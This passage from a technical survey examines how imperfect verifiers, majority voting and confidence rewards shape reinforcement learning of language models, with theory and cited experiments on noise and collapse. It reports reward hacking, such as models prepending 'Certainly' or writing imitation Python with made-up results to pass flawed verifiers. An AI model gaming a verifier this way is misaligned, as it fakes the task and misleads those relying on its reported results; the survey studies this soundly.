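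Real verifiers lie between these extremes. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier with no answer key that accepted 32 percent of a weak generator's wrong answers but 83 percent of a stronger one's. The verifier also rejected 49.0 percent of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, against 0.6 percent for the easiest. An engineer should therefore measure the false positive and false negative rates again on each new model's outputs.

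### The breakdown point

A stricter condition comes from Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, which introduced the idea of a breakdown point for training on verified synthetic data. A generator labels examples with an error rate *p*, a verifier filters the labels, and a new model learns from what remains. They prove that with unlimited data the new model becomes perfectly accurate if *p* is below

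$$p_\star = \frac{1}{1+\mathrm{FPR}/\mathrm{TPR}}$$

and always wrong if *p* is above it. The condition *p* < *p*⋆ is the same as (1 − *p*) × TPR > *p* × FPR, which means that the kept labels include more right ones than wrong ones. For rates of 0.8 and 0.3, *p*⋆ is 0.73. With no filter or a coin toss it is 0.5, and with a perfect verifier it is 1.

The two conditions give opposite results for a model with 20 percent accuracy and a verifier that accepts 80 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. Filtering raises the share of right answers to 40 percent, so under the *J* criterion the model improves. But the model's error rate of 0.8 exceeds *p*⋆, so under the breakdown criterion training fails completely. The results differ because the two theories describe different learners. A language model that samples its answers can reproduce a mixture that is 40 percent right. Feng and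 colleagues study a two-class classifier that always outputs the more common label, so it is wrong every time if 60 percent of the labels are wrong.

Such a classifier can also improve without a verifier, because it averages out random mistakes when fewer than half of the labels are wrong. This doesn't contradict the result for constant scores, since choosing the majority label is a selection rule. The gap between the criteria can also close over several rounds. If the model samples its answers and the filter's rates stay the same, the next round of filtering raises the share of right answers among those kept from 40 to 64 percent, and a majority rule would then succeed too. When there are many possible answers, greedy decoding needs only a plurality, so a right answer with a 40 percent share wins if no single wrong answer has more.

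Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a transformer trained on 200,000 examples to predict the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 symmetric matrices. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 1 percent of the true solution. With greedy decoding, the model solved 20.2 percent of the problems. When they used beam search to produce 50 candidates per problem, the best candidate was correct 60.4 percent of the time. But the candidate the model rated most probable was correct only 19.2 percent of the time, so the model's probabilities were not a reliable way to select the correct answers it produced.

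They then trained new models from scratch on the generator's greedy predictions, filtered by verifiers that kept every correct prediction and a chosen share of the incorrect ones. Without filtering, a new model did worse than the generator even with 10 million examples, 50 times as many as the generator was trained on. Filtering with a perfect verifier nearly doubled the accuracy. The new models began to beat the generator at a *p*⋆ of about 0.65, which corresponds to keeping 54 percent of the incorrect predictions.

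Feng and colleagues describe this threshold as close to the generator's error rate, but the greedy result implies an error rate of about 0.80. At the observed threshold, only about 32 percent of the kept predictions were correct. Evidently most of them didn't need to be, perhaps because numerical errors in different directions partly cancel. But verifiers that kept more than 54 percent of the incorrect predictions produced models worse than the generator, even when *J* was still positive. The *J* criterion assumes that training continues from the current model, whereas each new model here started from scratch and first had to relearn, from flawed data, what the generator could already do.

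In the second experiment, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a dataset of 307,000 news articles with human summaries, then used this generator to summarise all the articles. They compared three ways of choosing which summaries to train on: overlap with the human summary, the generator's own probabilities, and the probabilities of a fine-tuned Llama-3 model. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than the generator, by word overlap, but selecting with its probabilities worked about as well as selecting at random. Selecting with the generator's own probabilities produced a model that beat the generator.

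A version of *p*⋆ adapted to similarity scores ranked the selectors correctly, while their skill at writing summaries did not. So a verifier's error rates should be measured on the outputs it will judge, not inferred from its own performance on the task. Feng and colleagues suggest that the generator succeeded at self-selection by picking articles that were easy to learn from, so its success doesn't mean it could recognise good summaries in general. Most of these articles were also new to it, which brought in outside information that the eigenvalue model lacked when it chose among its own answers to a single problem.

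### How noise limits the step size

An update from a finite batch contains random error even when the verifier points in the right direction on average. Chojecki's variance inequality relates the two. Let *g* be the gradient of the true test score. The actual update is

$$\hat g = \rho g + \xi_G + \xi_V + b,$$

where ρ measures how well the update aligns with *g*, ξ_G is noise from sampling answers, ξ_V is noise from the verifier's mistakes, and *b* is a systematic error that the theorem treats as negligible. Let *L* be the maximum curvature of the test score, and let *n*_G and *n*_V be the variances of the two noise terms divided by the squared length of *g*. A step of size η is sure to raise the expected score if

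$$\rho > \frac{\eta L}{2}\left(\rho^2+n_G+n_V\right), \qquad\text{or}\qquad \eta < \frac{2\rho}{L(\rho^2+n_G+n_V)} \quad\text{for } \rho>0.$$

If the verifier's errors are random, the expected reward of an answer is FPR + *J* × *C*, where *C* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The constant FPR contributes nothing to the expected update. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the expected update is therefore exactly *J* times the gradient of accuracy, so ρ equals *J*.

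Suppose *L* is 1, ρ is 0.5, and each noise term has ten times the squared length of *g*. The step must then be smaller than 1/20.25, or about 0.05. Removing the verifier noise would roughly double this limit to 0.10. Quadrupling the batch size instead would cut both noise terms to a quarter and raise the limit to 0.19. If ρ were −0.5, no positive step would satisfy the condition at any batch size, because even a noiseless update would lower the score to first order.

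The inequality also gives a less optimistic estimate of how much a weak verifier slows training. The guaranteed gain per step is largest at half the maximum step size, where it is proportional to ρ²/(ρ² + *n*_G + *n*_V). When noise dominates, halving *J* cuts this gain to about a quarter, so training takes roughly four times as many steps. Rad and colleagues' estimate of twice as many steps applies when the step size is fixed and small.

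Chojecki draws two conclusions that are stronger than his mathematics supports. He advises practitioners to strengthen the verifier rather than the generator, but he acknowledges that the two noise terms enter the inequality in the same way. He also describes a "hallucination barrier" for a model that checks its own answers, assuming that ρ is near 1 and both noise terms are large. But if ρ were near 1, a smaller step would be enough to ensure progress. A more serious danger is that the model's judgements share the systematic errors of its answers. Those errors belong in the term *b*, which the theorem leaves out.

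### Random and systematic errors

A verifier's random errors occur at rates that depend only on whether an answer is right. The model can't learn to trigger or avoid them, so they weaken the signal for correctness without rewarding anything else. Systematic errors depend on some other feature of the answer, such as its wording. Training then also rewards that feature, and the verifier's error rates change as the feature becomes more or less common.

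In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums of decimal numbers, where the true answer is always known, and added chosen errors to a perfect verifier. The models began at about 20 percent accuracy and reached about 90 percent with the perfect verifier. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy.

Systematically rejecting right answers also mainly delayed improvement. In the most extreme case, the verifier rejected every right answer written in English, so *J* was barely above zero at the start. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then rose.

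Wrongly accepted answers did more lasting damage. When the verifier accepted any output containing the word "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but its accuracy stopped rising at 64.3 percent. When the accepted word was "python", the model wrote imitation code with made-up results, and accuracy fell to 0.6 percent. In both cases nearly every output eventually passed, so the verifier no longer distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

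Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by a pattern's conditional advantage, which is the average GRPO weight a perfect verifier would give to outputs containing that pattern. A positive value means that the pattern tends to accompany right answers. In their experiments, rewarding a common pattern whose conditional advantage was positive led to a plateau, while rewarding one whose conditional advantage was negative led to collapse. Rare patterns with a negative value usually died out before they could do harm.

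To measure a verifier, an engineer can also look for features that the accepted wrong answers share, then check how common each feature is and whether it tends to accompany right answers in the labelled sample. This check can't find a pattern that the model hasn't yet produced, but the initial error rate isn't a substitute for it. One verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the true value on either side, and another accepted only those on one side. The second made fewer mistakes at the start, but training with it led to a worse final result, apparently because it pushed the model towards consistently over- or underestimating.

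The same distinction helps resolve a 2026 dispute about how much noise reinforcement learning can tolerate. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 basic Python problems. They reversed every test result in a randomly chosen share of the groups, choosing new groups each time. With 20 percent of groups reversed, the average score stayed within one point of the 89.0 percent from clean training. At 30 percent, it was two points lower. The 95 percent interval at 20 percent noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the experiment doesn't rule out a moderate loss.

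Reversing a whole group is mild noise. It flips the sign of every training weight in the group, so if this happens with probability *r*, the expected update is multiplied by 1 − 2*r*, which is also *J*. Reversing individual answers at the same rate gives the same *J* but did more damage. At a rate of 10 percent, the best score was 86.4 percent, compared with 89.1 percent for whole groups. Part of the reason, with pass-or-fail rewards, is how GRPO treats a group of eight wrong answers. Reversing the whole group makes all eight pass, and GRPO still makes no update. Reversing one answer makes it the only one that passes, and GRPO gives it a large weight of 2.65.

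Results varied more when a language model, whose errors are not random, replaced the tests. Plesner and colleagues obtained a best score of 87.1 percent with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 70.4 percent with a 4-billion-parameter one. Each result comes from a single run.

Zhu and Kang (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They rechecked the wrong answer keys from Shao and colleagues' study of spurious rewards and found that at least 16 percent of them were actually correct. After removing these, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems with wrong keys. The model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct keys, and did no better than one rewarded only for formatting its answer correctly.

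These errors were systematic because the wrong keys were the model's own earlier mistakes. The model could easily match them, and its average reward was 149 percent higher than with correct keys. On a question with a wrong key, the verifier rejects every right answer and accepts one wrong answer, so *J* is negative for that question. If 10 percent of keys are wrong, overall *J* can still be close to 0.9, but more training makes the model worse on the affected questions. Zhu and Kang tested a correction, but it failed even when they supplied the true noise rate, because it assumes errors are equally likely on every question.

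At low error rates, the two papers differ less than their titles suggest. Zhu and Kang found an average loss of 1.5 points when 10 percent of the answer keys were wrong, and 9.8 points when all were. Their evidence from natural errors involves a much higher error rate: in 600 tasks that involve translating a question into a database query, they had to correct the reference query in 62 percent. Across five models, training on the original versions gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training on the corrected ones. Random noise well below 50 percent is often tolerable, but we can't assume the same for a fixed set of wrong keys with the same error rate.

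### Right answers with wrong reasoning

All these measurements depend on what counts as correct. Checking solutions against an answer key can let bad reasoning through, as with STaR's filter. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) compared answer checking with step-by-step checking over five rounds of self-training. In each round, Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K.

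The stricter method, Verified Self-Improvement, compares each final answer with the answer key and adds three checks. A program recalculates the arithmetic steps it can recognise, and at least 80 percent of them must be right. It also looks for quantities that change value without explanation and for impossible results, such as a negative number of people. In the first round, these checks rejected about 34 percent of the solutions with correct final answers.

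| Filter | GSM8K after round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | MATH-500 after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one random solution per problem) | 82.1% | 78.1% | 73.2% | 41.4% |
| Correct final answer | 84.8% | 86.6% | 85.8% | 46.2% |
| Correct answer and step-by-step checks | 84.2% | 88.2% | 91.0% | 51.2% |

The model started at 80.5 percent on GSM8K and 45.5 percent on MATH-500. The answer check was slightly ahead after one round, so a comparison that ended there would have favoured it. But its gains soon stopped, while the step-by-step checks kept improving the model.

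Zhang's acceptance counts show how much *J* depends on the standard. If the goal is a correct final answer, the answer key has a *J* of 1. Suppose instead that the goal is sound reasoning, and that the stricter checks identify it perfectly. Then about 31,000 of the 59,800 first-round solutions are sound. The answer key accepted all of these, but also about 15,900 of the 28,800 unsound ones, so its false positive rate is 0.55 and its *J* is 0.45.

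The stricter checks can still pass flawed solutions and reject sound ones. In about 22 percent of solutions with correct answers, the program found no arithmetic it could read, so these passed the arithmetic check automatically. It also can't detect when a correctly calculated step was the wrong one to take. Because it tracks quantities by matching their names, it may reject sound solutions that use the same name for two things. Some of the rejected solutions, which Zhang calls lucky guesses, were probably sound.

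None of the test conditions removed a random third of the correct-answer solutions, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of better reasoning from that of a smaller training set. The model was also limited to 1,536 tokens per solution when generating training data and 2,048 in the test, which is short for a model trained to reason at length. Some of the improvement with both filters may come from learning to finish within the limit. The 5.2-point difference between the filters is harder to explain this way, unless the stricter checks also favoured shorter solutions.

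## Using confidence or majority agreement as the verifier

Measuring a verifier's error rates requires labelled answers, which are often unavailable for the training questions. A common substitute is an internal signal that rewards answers the model is confident in or that most of its samples agree on. Computing this score takes almost no computation beyond generating the samples. Its covariance with correctness is positive on questions where the highest-scoring answer is right and negative where that answer is wrong. Whether training helps therefore depends on how often the highest-scoring answer is right and how training on one question affects the others.

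### How the signals are computed

Let *y* be an output of *L* tokens, let *S* be the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and let π*ₜ*(*v*) be the probability that the model gives token *v* at position *t*, given the text so far. He and colleagues compared four confidence rewards:

$$\begin{aligned}
R_{\text{prob}} &= \prod_{t=1}^{L}\pi_t(y_t)\\
R_{\text{log}} &= \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log\pi_t(y_t)\\
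R_{\text{ent}} &= \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_{v}\pi_t(v)\log\pi_t(v)\\
R_{\text{cert}} &= \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_{v}\frac{1}{S}\log\frac{1/S}{\pi_t(v)}
\end{aligned}$$

*R*_prob is the probability of the whole output, *R*_log is the average log-probability of its tokens, and *R*_ent is the negative average entropy of the model's predictions. *R*_cert, or self-certainty, measures how far those predictions are from a uniform distribution. It is zero when all tokens are equally likely and grows as the model assigns tiny probabilities to most of the vocabulary.

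In the last two formulas, the entropy and self-certainty at each position depend on the model's whole distribution, not on which token it samples. If the answer is a single token, every sample gets the same score, so the expected update is zero. In longer outputs, a token raises the reward only by making later tokens more predictable.

Majority voting requires answers that a program can extract and compare, so it suits maths problems better than essays. It counts all samples that reach the same answer together, however they are worded, so a correct answer may win even if no single text that reaches it is especially likely.

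### What sharpening theory proves

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, analysed self-training with these signals as a form of "sharpening", which moves probability towards the outputs the model already rates highest. Sharpening can't add information the model lacks, but the response a model rates highest may be one it rarely produces. Finding that response can be computationally intractable in the worst case, even though computing the probability of a given response is easy. Training can store the result of a long search in the model's parameters, so that later users don't have to repeat it.

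Greedy decoding doesn't always find the most likely response. Suppose the first token is "So" with probability 0.6 or "Let" with probability 0.4, and "So" has three equally likely continuations while "Let" has only one. Greedy decoding picks "So" and ends with a response of probability 0.2, although the response that starts with "Let" has probability 0.4. But once a response has probability above one half, greedy decoding always finds it.

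In the theorems, the reward is the log-probability of the whole response under the original model. Let *y*\*(*x*) be the most likely response to prompt *x*. A model counts as sharpened if it gives *y*\* a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts. One way to get there is to draw *N* responses per prompt, keep the most probable one and fine-tune on it. Another is reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. The best solution to that problem is proportional to

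$$\pi(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

This is the temperature formula applied to whole responses instead of single tokens. A penalty of β = 1 corresponds to a temperature of 0.5.

The cost depends on the coverage coefficient,

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

which is the average number of samples needed before *y*\* appears. If *y*\* has a probability of 1 percent on every prompt, *C* is 100. Whole texts can be far less likely than that. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about 1 in 38,000. Huang and colleagues prove that the fine-tuning method succeeds with a number of samples proportional to *C*/(δε²), apart from logarithmic factors and a term for the size of the model class. In the worst case, any method that only draws samples from the original model and computes their probabilities needs a number that grows like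 *C*/ε². They also analyse a looser definition, in which nearly optimal responses count too, and it requires less coverage.

Reinforcement learning can avoid dependence on *C* if it actively explores responses the original model rarely gives and the model class has a suitable structure. The most likely response must also be more likely than any other by a fixed margin, because otherwise the reward hardly distinguishes them.

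None of these theorems shows that *y*\* is correct, so its correctness has to be tested. Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks. They drew 50 responses to each question and chose the most probable one. Compared with greedy decoding, this raised accuracy in 24 of the 42 model-task combinations and lowered it in 18. Majority voting raised accuracy in 40. On the MATH benchmark, Mistral-7B scored 23.0 percent with greedy decoding, about 29 percent with the most probable response and about 40 percent with majority voting.

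The largest gain from choosing by probability was on physics questions, where it more than doubled the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B. But that model started at 14.7 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so at least part of the gain probably came from giving answers in a readable form. On the two maths benchmarks, at least one of 50 samples was correct for 82 to 98 percent of questions. The main difficulty, as with Feng and colleagues' eigenvalue model, was that the most probable candidate was often wrong.

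### Why majority voting favours the initial leader

He and colleagues derive what repeated majority voting does to a single question. They treat each round as a reinforcement learning problem with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current model. The solution multiplies the probability of every output with the majority answer by α = e^(1/β) and rescales. If the majority answer has a probability of *p*, then

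$$p' = \frac{\alpha p}{\alpha p+1-p}, \qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'} = \alpha\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Each round multiplies the majority answer's odds by α, so after *k* rounds they have grown by a factor of α*ᵏ*. The combined share of all other answers eventually falls to about 1/α of its previous value each round, which is the geometric convergence in the theorem.

Suppose a wrong answer starts at 40 percent, and the correct answer and another wrong answer start at 30 percent each. If α is 2, the shares change as follows.

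| Round | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 57% | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 84% | 8% | 8% |

The model eventually produces only texts that end in the majority answer, in the same relative proportions as the original model. It therefore keeps all of the original's ways of arguing for that answer.

A real gradient step covers only part of the distance to this solution. The proof assumes that every step covers at least some fixed fraction of it, so training converges more slowly but to the same limit. To check this, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on four maths problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per vote. The leading answers began with shares of 7 to 15 percent, and after 50 steps those same answers each had at least 98.5 percent.

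The theorem also assumes that the majority answer stays the same throughout training. This is reasonable with 1,024 samples but less so with the eight that He and colleagues normally used. If a model gives three answers 40, 30 and 30 percent of the time, and ties are broken at random, the most common answer wins a vote of eight samples only 48 percent of the time. If the correct answer won the first vote, the large step in the example would raise it to 46 percent, ahead of the original leader at 31 percent. Small steps average over many votes, which usually favours the original leader, but chance can still determine which answer wins when the shares are close.

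More votes reduce this randomness, but they don't make the model's favourite answer, the one it is most likely to give, more likely to be correct. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two sources of error for questions with two possible answers. If the model is correct with probability ρ, the chance that *m* votes select an answer other than its favourite is at most exp(−2*m*(ρ − ½)²). If the model is right 40 percent of the time, the majority of nine votes is correct 27 percent of the time, and the majority of 65 votes only about 5 percent. Wang and colleagues point out that a wrong favourite generally can't be detected without outside information, because a confident mistake produces the same votes as a confident correct answer.

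The penalty in the theorem compares each new model with the one just before it. If it compared every model with the original instead, the majority in the example would stop at 57 percent. In practice, such a penalty has to be strong to make a difference. He and colleagues tried β = 0.005 and found that it delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. They attribute the small effect to competing pressures in the optimisation, but a simpler explanation is that, by the formula, a penalty this weak would still let the odds grow by a factor of e²⁰⁰.

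### Early gains and later collapse

With many training questions, majority voting can work well at first. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition maths problems, and tested it on three other such sets. Early in training, majority voting matched or exceeded training with the true answers, but then accuracy fell while the voting reward kept rising. They varied the temperature, the number of samples, the batch settings and the penalty, and nearly every run eventually declined. With the most stable combination they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

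Training collapsed sooner when the model drew more samples per question. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer completed a full pass through the data without collapsing. This fits the theory, because a majority vote over more samples is more likely to pick the model's most probable answer. Splitting each batch of 64 into single-question updates caused collapse within 20 steps, since most of those updates used rewards computed from an older version of the model.

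Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found the same pattern with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 32 samples per problem. They trained on three collections of maths problems and tested on other problems. With the MATH problems and with 919 older AIME problems, majority voting matched the best accuracy of training with true answers. With the third collection, DAPO, it reached 75 percent of that accuracy, peaking after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsing. At its peak, majority voting roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on all three training sets. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

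Shafayat and colleagues explain that a model can earn the maximum reward by giving one fixed answer to every question. A model that always answered correctly would also earn the maximum, so the explanation also has to include why training reaches the fixed answer more easily.

To see whether confidence training corrects answers to individual questions, He et al. trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 problems, using *R*_log as the reward. After 100 rounds, the greedy answer had changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more certain of its original answer, so confidence training on isolated problems mostly amplifies the model's existing preferences.

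The confidence rewards also fail in ways that the voting reward doesn't. *R*_prob favours short outputs because it multiplies token probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, cutting an output from 100 tokens to 50 makes the reward about 190 times larger. In the experiments, the model trained with *R*_prob wrote shorter and shorter answers.

Averaging over tokens removes the direct benefit of brevity, but it rewards repetition. Suppose a model pads the 100-token output with 100 repeated tokens, each with a probability of 0.99. The typical token probability rises from 0.90 to 0.94, even though the padding adds nothing. Training with either *R*_log or *R*_ent led to repetitive text. He and colleagues suggest average log-probability to fix the brevity problem, but that is the formula for *R*_log, so it replaces brevity with repetition. Self-certainty and majority voting declined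 more slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data. Self-certainty was also the least sensitive to settings, though it improved accuracy less.

### Why more problems make collapse likelier

The theorem for a single question doesn't explain why a model would give the same answer to different questions, or why He and colleagues found that small training sets were safe. They trained on random subsets of DAPO for 600 steps. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but consistently collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds. The model trained on 32 problems also stayed closer to the original, with a KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) of 0.057, about half the figure for 512 problems. They suggest that a small set changes the model only locally.

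Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, gives a more detailed explanation. Each problem has two possible answers, and *zᵢ* is the logit of one of them on problem *i*. The logit depends partly on a parameter that belongs to that problem alone and partly on one shared by all *N* problems, such as a general preference for one answer. With majority voting, the logits change on average as

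$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\bar F,$$

where *F* is the push from voting on one problem, *F̄* is its average over all problems, and λ is the strength of the shared parameter. The first term makes the model more certain of its current favourite on each problem, and the second moves every problem towards the same answer.

Suppose λ is 0.1, so the shared coefficient λ² is 0.01. With 32 problems, the per-problem coefficient 1/*N* is about 0.03, three times as large as the shared one. With 512 problems it is 0.002, a fifth as large, because each problem gets a smaller share of the training while the shared parameter gets all of it. If half the problems lean one way and half the other, their pushes on the shared parameter initially cancel. Random sampling then upsets the balance, and the imbalance grows as long as enough problems remain undecided, which with three votes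 per problem means the favourite answer has a probability below about 79 percent. If the problems settle first, the imbalance stops growing before it can change their answers.

In Ding's simulations with λ = 0.1 and favourites that started at 62 percent, collapse became likely at about 536 problems. This is close to the range that He and colleagues observed, but Ding chose λ rather than measuring it in a language model, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

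Ding's experiments with a small transformer provide better evidence for the mechanism. The task was to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Ding built one version in which any general preference for one answer cancels out, and it never collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias to it, collapse returned, and with a strong enough bias nearly every run collapsed. Another remedy, a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across the batch, stopped the network from always giving the same answer. Accuracy still fell to chance, though, because the answers began to follow another pattern unrelated to the task.

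The safe number of problems for a given model is still hard to predict. Forecasts based on Ding's initial networks were right in 71 percent of cases. When wrong, they mostly underestimated the risk, partly because the connections between problems changed during training.

### Why training on wrong majorities can help

In one experiment, He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which a wrong answer had won more than 40 percent of 64 votes, and trained the model by majority voting on only these problems. After 100 steps, none of the winning answers was correct, but accuracy on the AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 competition problems improved.

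One proposed explanation is the "lucky hit", a term from earlier work that *TRUER* (2026) discusses. When the majority answer is wrong, samples with a *different* wrong answer still correctly get a reward of zero. If 20 percent of samples give the majority answer, 5 percent the correct one and 75 percent something else, three quarters of the rewards match those from an answer key. Despite this agreement, the verifier accepts none of the correct answers and 21 percent of the wrong ones, so its *J* is −0.21, and training still makes the correct answer less likely on that question. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the wrong majority answers were also more common, which leaves less room for lucky hits.

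The improvement must therefore have come from the effect of training on *other* problems. Outputs that agree with the majority are at least complete and contain an answer that a program can extract, even when that answer is wrong. Rewarding them could teach the model to finish its solutions and present its answers properly, which would help on any maths problem. He et al. cite earlier work that attributes the early gains from such rewards to learning the correct format. Random rewards may have similarly helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B by bringing out habits it already had. Training on the same 32 problems with a reward only for format would test this explanation.

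A second experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. The model trained on six problems, one at a time, and although the highest-reward sample was usually wrong, the model's answers to two unseen problems changed from wrong to right. But its answers to the same two problems had also changed from wrong to right when it trained on them directly, so they may have been easy to change.

### Where the signals are useful

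The best case for internal signals is test-time training, where a model trains on the unlabelled questions it has to answer. These question sets are often small, which lowers the risk of collapse, and people need answers only to those questions. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 40 problems of AMC 2023. Accuracy rose and then levelled off without collapsing, and accuracy on AIME 2024 also improved.

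Test-time training can exceed the limit that the convergence theorem implies. If the model settled on its initial majority answer to every question, its single attempts would end up about as accurate as majority voting with the original model. He and colleagues, some of whom helped develop the method, trained two models on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 68.1 percent on single attempts, compared with 50.8 percent for a vote over 1,024 samples from the original model. The figures for the 1.5-billion-parameter version were 48.9 and 37.3 percent. The larger model's gain is equivalent to about five problems, so the leading answer must have changed on several problems. Apparently what the model learned on some problems helped it on others, as in the experiment with wrong majorities.

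Shafayat and colleagues found smaller benefits when they compared majority voting before and after test-time training. Their comparison is more useful for anyone who can draw several samples per question, since voting with the original model requires no training.

An average gain can also hide losses. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems across three models and two benchmarks. Before training, the models could solve 44.5 percent of the problems. They learned to solve another 0.7 percent, while accuracy fell on 21.6 percent. The results depended strongly on the model. On MATH-500, accuracy fell on 53.8 percent of problems for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct but only 0.8 percent for Qwen3-4B.

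Lin and colleagues describe such problems as corrupted from correct to incorrect, which probably overstates the damage. Llama's average score on MATH-500 rose from 43.9 to 52.1 percent. Even with perfect accuracy on all other problems, it would still have to solve some of the "degraded" ones to reach that score, unless the score and the figure for degraded problems come from different points in training.

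The timing of collapse may help identify models worth training. He et al. define the "model collapse step" as the training step at which fewer than 1 percent of the voting rewards agree with rewards based on the true answers. Among seven models from three families, those that collapsed later generally gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. The test used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the full training runs.

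This test requires labelled problems because its definition compares the voting rewards with true ones, although He and colleagues say that it needs no true answers. Seven models are also a small sample. In other runs, the larger of two models from the same family collapsed sooner, so the test may be less reliable for comparing models of different sizes.

### Methods for delaying collapse

Shafayat and colleagues found three simple remedies. The first was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small labelled set. One percent of DAPO, or about 170 problems, was enough to choose a good stopping point for all their test sets. The procedure then relies partly on an external signal, but it needs far fewer labels than training on labelled answers would.

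They also took a majority vote over the original model's samples once and kept those answers as fixed labels. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as with continually updated votes. The fixed labels still contain the original model's mistakes, but the model can no longer change its own target. The third remedy was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, judged by how strongly the original model's samples agreed. This prevented collapse over three passes through the data, and accuracy was comparable to training on all of DAPO with true answers.

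Most methods from 2026 adjust training according to how reliable the votes appear to be. In a pilot study, *Hi-TTRL* (2026) found that groups of 16 samples with little agreement had unreliable labels but large updates, while those with strong agreement had reliable labels but small updates. GRPO's normalisation explains the difference in update size. If two of 16 samples match the voted answer, each gets a weight of 2.65, but if 14 match, each gets only 0.38. Hi-TTRL gives the model hints that increase agreement where it is low and reduce it where it is high.

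Lin and colleagues use the flip rate, which is how often the majority answer to a problem changes from one training step to the next. It rises while no answer has a stable lead and falls once one becomes dominant. Their method, TTRL-Guard, reduces rewards while the majority is unstable and gives small rewards to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes. It also skips some updates on problems that were once contested but now have a dominant answer. The table compares the average single-attempt accuracy of TTRL-Guard, plain majority voting and two other methods on four maths benchmarks. CoVerRL trains a verifier alongside the generator, and SCOPE weights votes by the model's confidence in each reasoning step.

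| Method | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.3% | 36.3% | 19.3% |
| Majority voting | 24.1% | 42.3% | 57.6% |
| CoVerRL | 27.6% | 43.3% | 58.0% |
| SCOPE | 29.6% | 42.0% | 59.5% |
| TTRL-Guard | 29.2% | 45.5% | 59.7% |

Except for the Llama model, the improvements over plain voting are modest compared with the gains from plain voting itself. The evidence that a falling flip rate predicts damage is also weaker than it appears. Lin and colleagues show that correct answers lost the vote over time on problems where the model ended up worse or always wrong, but selecting problems by their outcome made some decline inevitable.

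Wang and colleagues similarly update the model more cautiously on questions where the vote is close. Their method matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. They designed it to reduce the effects of random voting errors, and they don't claim that it corrects the model when its most common answer is wrong.

*Dual Consensus* (2026) tries to escape wrong majorities with a two-stage vote and no outside model. This can work only if the model's samples contain some sign of the mistake, such as an answer that changes when the model approaches the question differently. CoVerRL has a similar limit because its verifier learns from the majority answers and can inherit their errors, as *TRUER* notes.

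An outside check can correct a mistake that a model makes confidently. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder benchmarks, so voting is least reliable where a model has the most to learn. Its method gives more weight to votes that pass a check with an external tool, so a correct minority answer can outweigh a more common wrong one.

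## Using the model as judge of its own answers

Without a tool or an answer key, a developer can ask the model whether its answer is right. Like confidence, this judgment is an internal signal, but the model computes it differently. It is more useful when the model finds checking easier than answering and doesn't repeat its original mistakes when it checks.

### What a verdict adds to confidence

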